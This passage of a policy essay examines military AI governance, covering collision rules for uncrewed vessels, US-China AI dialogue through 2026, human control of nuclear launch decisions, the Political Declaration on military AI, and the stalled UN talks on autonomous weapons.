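The memorandum's rules also assume that people are aboard. It says commanders should not shine a laser at another ship's personnel, but it has no rule against blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link. Some other rules require precautions that an uncrewed boat cannot take, such as keeping a lookout on duty around the clock.

Governments could fix much of this with a few sentences extending the rules to uncrewed vessels and aircraft. Changing the general collision regulations will take longer. In early 2024 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, planned to issue voluntary guidance for autonomous ships in 2025 and make it mandatory in 2028.

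Compliance with the rules is a bigger problem than gaps in what they cover. Shugart's CNAS report describes Chinese warships passing dangerously close to crewed American ships, even though the existing rules clearly cover such encounters. A captain who takes such risks with a crewed destroyer has even less reason to be careful around an uncrewed boat. Better rules would still help crews that want to avoid a collision but do not know what an autonomous system will do.

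### Whether China's military will talk

In May 2022 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, responded to the essay that Horowitz, Kahn and Resnick Samotin had just published on the risks of adopting AI too slowly or too fast. He argued in CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* that the United States would still face the risk of accidents in Chinese systems even if it eliminated accidents in its own. For example, a faulty Chinese warning system might report an American attack that was not happening. Allen agreed that talks could reduce this risk, but he doubted that China's military wanted them. The Pentagon twice asked to discuss the subject while he was director of strategy and policy at its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and the Chinese military refused both times to put it on the agenda.

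Some prominent Chinese figures had called for such talks. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel, suggested in 2020 that the two countries would need more rules on AI, which Horowitz and Scharre found encouraging. Allen's evidence is stronger, because he knew how the Chinese military had responded to actual requests. He thought China gained a good reputation by calling for dialogue while avoiding the burdens of taking part. He also warned against treating the Foreign Ministry's statements as commitments by the military, which belongs to the Communist Party rather than the government.

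His objection weakens the case for a negotiated agreement more than the case for Shugart's unilateral declaration. It also describes the situation in 2022, and the American and Chinese governments have talked about AI several times since. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Progress then stopped for a while. When President Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a possible area for cooperation, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler describe that meeting in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). They wanted the next one to cover conventional weapons, including what should happen if one country's autonomous ship collides with another's.

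Trump and Xi met again in Beijing in May 2026. American media reported that autonomous weapons were one of three AI topics scheduled for the summit, but The Wire China noted that neither government had officially confirmed this. A Chinese spokesman said the leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*.

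The plan became more specific in September. Before Xi's visit to Washington, US officials proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. After the visit, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named using the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. China gave a vaguer account but said that AI must stay under human control. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Erica Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the arrangements as confidence-building measures because they limit neither side's AI and include no means of enforcement or verification.

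The proposed channel resembles the one Kahn wants for explaining accidents, but it may not cover the same accidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a way to warn the other side about serious incidents involving a country's own AI models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Under that description, a collision between two drone boats might not qualify. As of November 17, officials had not publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

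By the American account, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) attributes this account to Bessent. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives a fuller quotation, which is narrower in one respect: advanced AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The kind of incident Kahn worries about would begin with something like a patrol drone turning to avoid a jet, which is hardly a major military action. More than a week after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

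These discussions also do not fully resolve Allen's objection. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the September preparations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the AI exchanges within consultations on trade. Xi heads the party that controls the military, so he could order his officers to take part, but a ship's captain would not know from Xi's promise to Trump how to respond to an approaching drone. The maritime safety talks that Horowitz and Shugart want to build on would be a better place to settle such procedures because they already bring together officers from the two militaries.

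## Human control of nuclear weapons and the declaration on military AI

Two presidents can more easily carry out a promise to each other when they make the relevant decision themselves, as they do with nuclear weapons. In *Mending the "Broken Arrow"*, which the website War on the Rocks published in November 2022, Kahn urged the five major nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) to declare jointly that people would always control the use of these weapons. "Broken arrow" is the US military's term for an accident involving a nuclear weapon, and the Pentagon listed 32 such accidents in 1981.

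Under Kahn's proposal, each state would keep a human in the loop for nuclear command and control, so that every launch needed a person's final confirmation. States would also keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed platforms, especially autonomous ones. Kahn was more concerned about future uncrewed aircraft and submarines than about ballistic missiles, which also have no crew but launch only after a chain of people, from the head of state down to the launch officers, has acted. She also wanted people to stay involved in early warning, the detection of incoming attacks.

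### Petrov and Perimeter

In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, although the warning should have set off preparations for retaliation. Kahn fears that as algorithms take over such work, nobody will be in Petrov's position when the technology fails.

Petrov was useful because he doubted the warning system. In his place, an officer with a strong automation bias could have reported the false alarm as real while still satisfying any rule that required a human in the loop.

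Kahn's other Soviet example is Perimeter, also known as the "dead hand", which people often describe as a machine for launching missiles automatically after a nuclear attack. By her account, if the system lost contact with the Soviet leadership, it only transferred the authority to launch to junior officers, who still had to decide whether to do so. Since even the closest thing to an automatic system left the choice to people, Kahn concludes that a promise to keep a human in the loop would formalize existing practice and require no concessions.

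That argument is convincing for the launch decision but less so for uncrewed platforms. Russia was already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-capable underwater drone, and would have had to give it up or argue that the rule didn't apply. The United States would have lost much less, because its Air Force had already indicated that the B-21 bomber, which can fly without a crew, would carry nuclear weapons only with a person flying it. Kahn replies that no country had yet put machine learning into its nuclear-armed platforms, so none would lose an existing capability. But a government that has spent years developing a weapon would probably still see giving it up as a loss.

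### What Biden and Xi agreed

The United States, Britain and France made a similar commitment in a 2022 paper for the United Nations. They promised human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, though the paper does not mention AI (Shanahan, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, 2025). In a narrower statement on November 16, 2024, President Biden and China's President Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

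Two years after Kahn's article, four of the five powers, all but Russia, had made some version of the promise. She had been right that rivals could agree on it despite their other quarrels. But Biden and Xi's statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information behind it, and left out uncrewed platforms. In November 2026, the month of Trump and Xi's reported understanding on military AI, they and Vladimir Putin also reached agreements on nuclear risks despite their divisions over Ukraine, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). This supports Kahn's view that a war need not prevent nuclear powers from discussing shared dangers.

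### How much a cheap promise is worth

Singer (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that the Biden-Xi statement was easy to make because neither leader would ever have considered letting AI decide on a launch. He thinks authoritarian rulers are even less likely to do so than elected ones. Militaries also have little use for AI in such decisions, because they need it to find moving targets quickly, whereas nuclear targets are usually large and planners pick them in advance. Singer's article in AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions.

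If Singer is right, Kahn was correct that states give up nothing by making the promise, but it also won't change what they do. Perimeter is some evidence against Singer. Soviet leaders did not let a machine choose, but they built a system that would take the choice out of their own hands in an emergency. Leaders may also accept more automation as they get less time to decide. Singer writes that they traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response, and that hypersonic weapons that maneuver around sensors could leave them less than ten. Kahn wanted an agreement in 2022 because no state was yet confident enough to put AI into nuclear command, so none had a system to defend.

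If a country promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons before it is tempted to automate them, the promise may influence what its engineers build. It would do much less to reassure other countries in a crisis, because they cannot inspect its launch procedures. The part of Kahn's proposal that Biden and Xi left out would have been somewhat easier to check, because outsiders could at least see whether a new bomber had a cockpit.

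Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, raises a more serious objection. Kahn had cited his opposition to giving algorithms control of American nuclear weapons. He welcomes the Biden-Xi statement but thinks it distracts from how AI could shape what leaders believe is happening. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command and communications, and many conventional sensors and intelligence networks feed into them.

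Suppose software that tracks an enemy's missile launchers mistakes a routine exercise for preparations to fire. An analyst uses a chatbot to summarize the night's reports, and the summary leaves out how uncertain the identification was. The president reads that an attack is likely and orders a strike. A human made the decision, as Biden and Xi agreed, but the president didn't know that AI had contributed to the warning.

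American commanders already planned to use AI for advice. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would speed up decision-making but remain under human authority. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and to study how AI in conventional systems might affect nuclear decisions. A government could do both without a rival's agreement. Kahn warned in 2022 that an algorithm could misread human actions and wrongly indicate escalation. She called for people to be involved in early warning to catch such errors. This would work only if they had time to check the warning and some independent evidence to check it against.

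### The Political Declaration

The US State Department had tried to include nuclear weapons in a broader set of rules. In February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in the Netherlands, it unveiled the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse the non-binding declaration agree, among other things, to test systems rigorously, reduce unintended bias and use AI in accordance with international law. That October, the American Society of International Law reported in *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023) that no endorsing states had yet been announced.

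Vice President Kamala Harris said in November 2023 that 31 countries had endorsed the declaration, and the number had reached 49 by January 2024, when Kahn assessed it in Lawfare. The revised version combined the original 12 principles into 10 and added material on automation bias and on using AI to protect civilians, but it dropped the provision on nuclear weapons. That provision had used the same broad language about "informing and executing" decisions as the 2022 paper. It may have been dropped because most of the countries the United States hoped to recruit have no nuclear weapons. Kahn suggested that the nuclear powers make a separate commitment, which she thought "could be an easy win". Biden and Xi made part of that commitment ten months later.

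Kahn most liked that the declaration covered all military AI. The UN talks had centered on lethal autonomous weapons, and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments had agreed to at the November 2023 AI summit in Britain, applied only to commercial AI. A treaty on autonomous weapons, for example, would probably not cover the software that American commanders later used to find targets in Iran, since people approved the strikes, but the Political Declaration's principles on testing and automation bias would apply to it.

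Kahn also valued the range of states that endorsed the declaration. They came from all five UN regional groups and included Malawi and Singapore, a leading developer of AI. China and Russia did not endorse it. She called the declaration the most comprehensive confidence-building measure that states had agreed on for military AI, but it did little to help the United States and its main rivals understand each other. Its principles mostly concern how each government runs its own programs, so a Chinese general would learn little about an American drone from them. The declaration could still make accidents less likely by encouraging endorsers to build more reliable systems. Kahn wanted regular meetings, a way to measure progress, and Track II dialogues, in which experts who do not formally represent their governments would compare methods for evaluating machine learning.

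Kahn praised the United States for adopting a policy on autonomy in weapon systems as early as 2012, but called its initial failure to encourage similar policies abroad a "missed opportunity". The policy, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, does not ban autonomous weapons but sets requirements meant to reduce the chance that they will fail and attack unintended targets, and to limit the damage if they do. From 2020 the Pentagon also discussed good practice through its AI Partnership for Defense, but only 16 countries took part. It updated the directive in January 2023, a few weeks before the State Department unveiled the Political Declaration. It is hard to know how many other countries would have copied the directive in 2012, when few armed forces had much AI to regulate, but promoting it then would at least have given them a model before they bought autonomous weapons.

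### The dispute over binding law

Governments began informal UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a formal expert group in 2016. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. By 2023 they had not even agreed on what a lethal autonomous weapon was. Most states wanted a binding agreement, while the United States preferred non-binding statements about how existing law applies.

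Kahn's objections to a treaty are mostly practical. In 2022 she wrote that a multilateral treaty would be the ideal form for her nuclear proposal but was unlikely because of tensions between the nuclear powers. She also feared that rigid rules, adopted while militaries were only starting to use machine learning, might later prove unsuitable or even reduce stability. In February 2026 Horowitz and Kahn added that UN negotiators risked losing touch with what militaries were doing. States were already fielding AI with inconsistent policies or none at all, and their militaries wanted to learn how to use it safely and effectively.

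Besides accidents between rivals, supporters of binding law worry that an autonomous weapon could work exactly as designed and kill someone whom no person chose to attack. Neither better testing nor a hotline between governments would prevent such a death. Supporters want the law to require that people control these weapons and answer for what the weapons do. They want it soon, because armies will be reluctant to give up weapons they have come to rely on. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

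In July 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a treaty by 2026 to ban lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war, and to regulate all other autonomous weapons. Some campaigners saw the Political Declaration as an attempt to prevent such a treaty. An official of the Stop Killer Robots campaign called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". The campaigners had some reason for suspicion, since the United States was promoting voluntary principles while opposing binding rules.

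However, a treaty might not bind the countries with the most advanced weapons. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions negotiated them outside the consensus system, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. Countries can also withdraw from treaties, as five European countries that border Russia did from the landmine treaty after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But they had to give formal notice and face public criticism, while a government can abandon a political declaration by no longer acting on it.

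Kahn has the better case on accidents and misreadings, because crews need procedures now and a weapons treaty might not include any. But the supporters of binding law are more persuasive about civilians killed by weapons that work as intended, since confidence-building measures were never designed to prevent those deaths.

### Why nuclear non-proliferation is a poor model

Some leaders of AI companies have proposed a different kind of international control. Sam Altman and colleagues at OpenAI called for an agency on the scale of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also cited the IAEA as a guide. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues that this model depends on features of nuclear technology that AI lacks.

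A country that wants a nuclear bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium. Both are scarce, so the states that control them can withhold them. Horowitz and Kahn call the non-proliferation system essentially an export cartel. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced computer chip. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes most of the best ones, using machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of restricted chips to China, and Chinese companies may eventually make their own. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips developers need, and a trained model is software that anyone can copy.

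Acquiring even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. AI also has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Horowitz and Kahn therefore prefer to work through existing bodies that deal with particular uses of technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration.

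They make a strong case against a complete lockdown of AI but a weaker one against partial controls. They accept that export controls can gain time, and a few years might be valuable if AI is advancing quickly. They also concede that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons, though they consider this unproven. The FDA can keep a drug off the market until its maker shows that it is safe and effective. A similar body for AI would need much more power than most standards organizations have.

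Kahn rejects nuclear non-proliferation as a model for military AI but borrows other nuclear models, such as the Washington–Moscow hotline. Non-proliferation is meant to keep a technology from spreading, and militaries around the world already have AI. The hotline is the more useful precedent because it helped two countries that already had nuclear weapons avoid a war.

### Middle powers without Washington or Beijing

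International support for even voluntary principles had weakened by 2026. At the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 countries endorsed the final document, *Pathways to Action*. About 60 had endorsed each of the two earlier documents, the 2023 *Call to Action* and the 2024 *Blueprint for Action*. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the new document, although both had supported the first. They also sent much smaller delegations than to the 2024 summit in South Korea.

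In their article for CFR that February, Horowitz and Kahn attributed much of the decline to the Trump administration's disruption of American alliances. Governments unsure of their relationship with Washington hesitate to sign principles it might oppose. Horowitz and Kahn urged middle powers to lead REAIM anyway. The Netherlands had started the process, South Korea and Singapore had hosted the second summit, and Spain had hosted the third, so these countries did not need a great power to organize it. Middle powers could help one another and poorer countries set rules and learn to use military AI safely. They would keep inviting the United States and China without worrying about how much either took part.

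This could help a smaller country that is buying its first AI-enabled drones and has few people who know how to test them. It would do much less to prevent an incident between American and Chinese forces, which is the main purpose of Kahn's proposed agreement on autonomous systems. Middle powers also seem to have been losing interest or nerve, since the absence of the United States and China accounts for only two of the roughly 25 missing endorsements.

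Activity under the Political Declaration also seems to have declined. Horowitz and Kahn suggested that REAIM take over some of the training and assistance "previously done" under it, which implies that this work had stopped or shrunk by February 2026. The United States had not necessarily withdrawn formally from the declaration, but the follow-up that Kahn had considered essential two years earlier appears to have depended heavily on American leadership.

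The UN talks did no better. In November 2026 seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons at a conference in Geneva. Midway through the meeting, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and that the United States had also worked to weaken the text. At about 3:30 a.m. on the last day, "negotiate" was replaced with "elaborate", and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed.

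The conference agreed to develop a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Horowitz and Kahn had called the UN talks "glacial" nine months earlier, and the result supports that description. It also shows that many middle powers want something different from what they recommend. Løvold argues that states serious about a treaty will now have to pursue it outside the convention, where Russia and the United States could not veto it but could ignore it.
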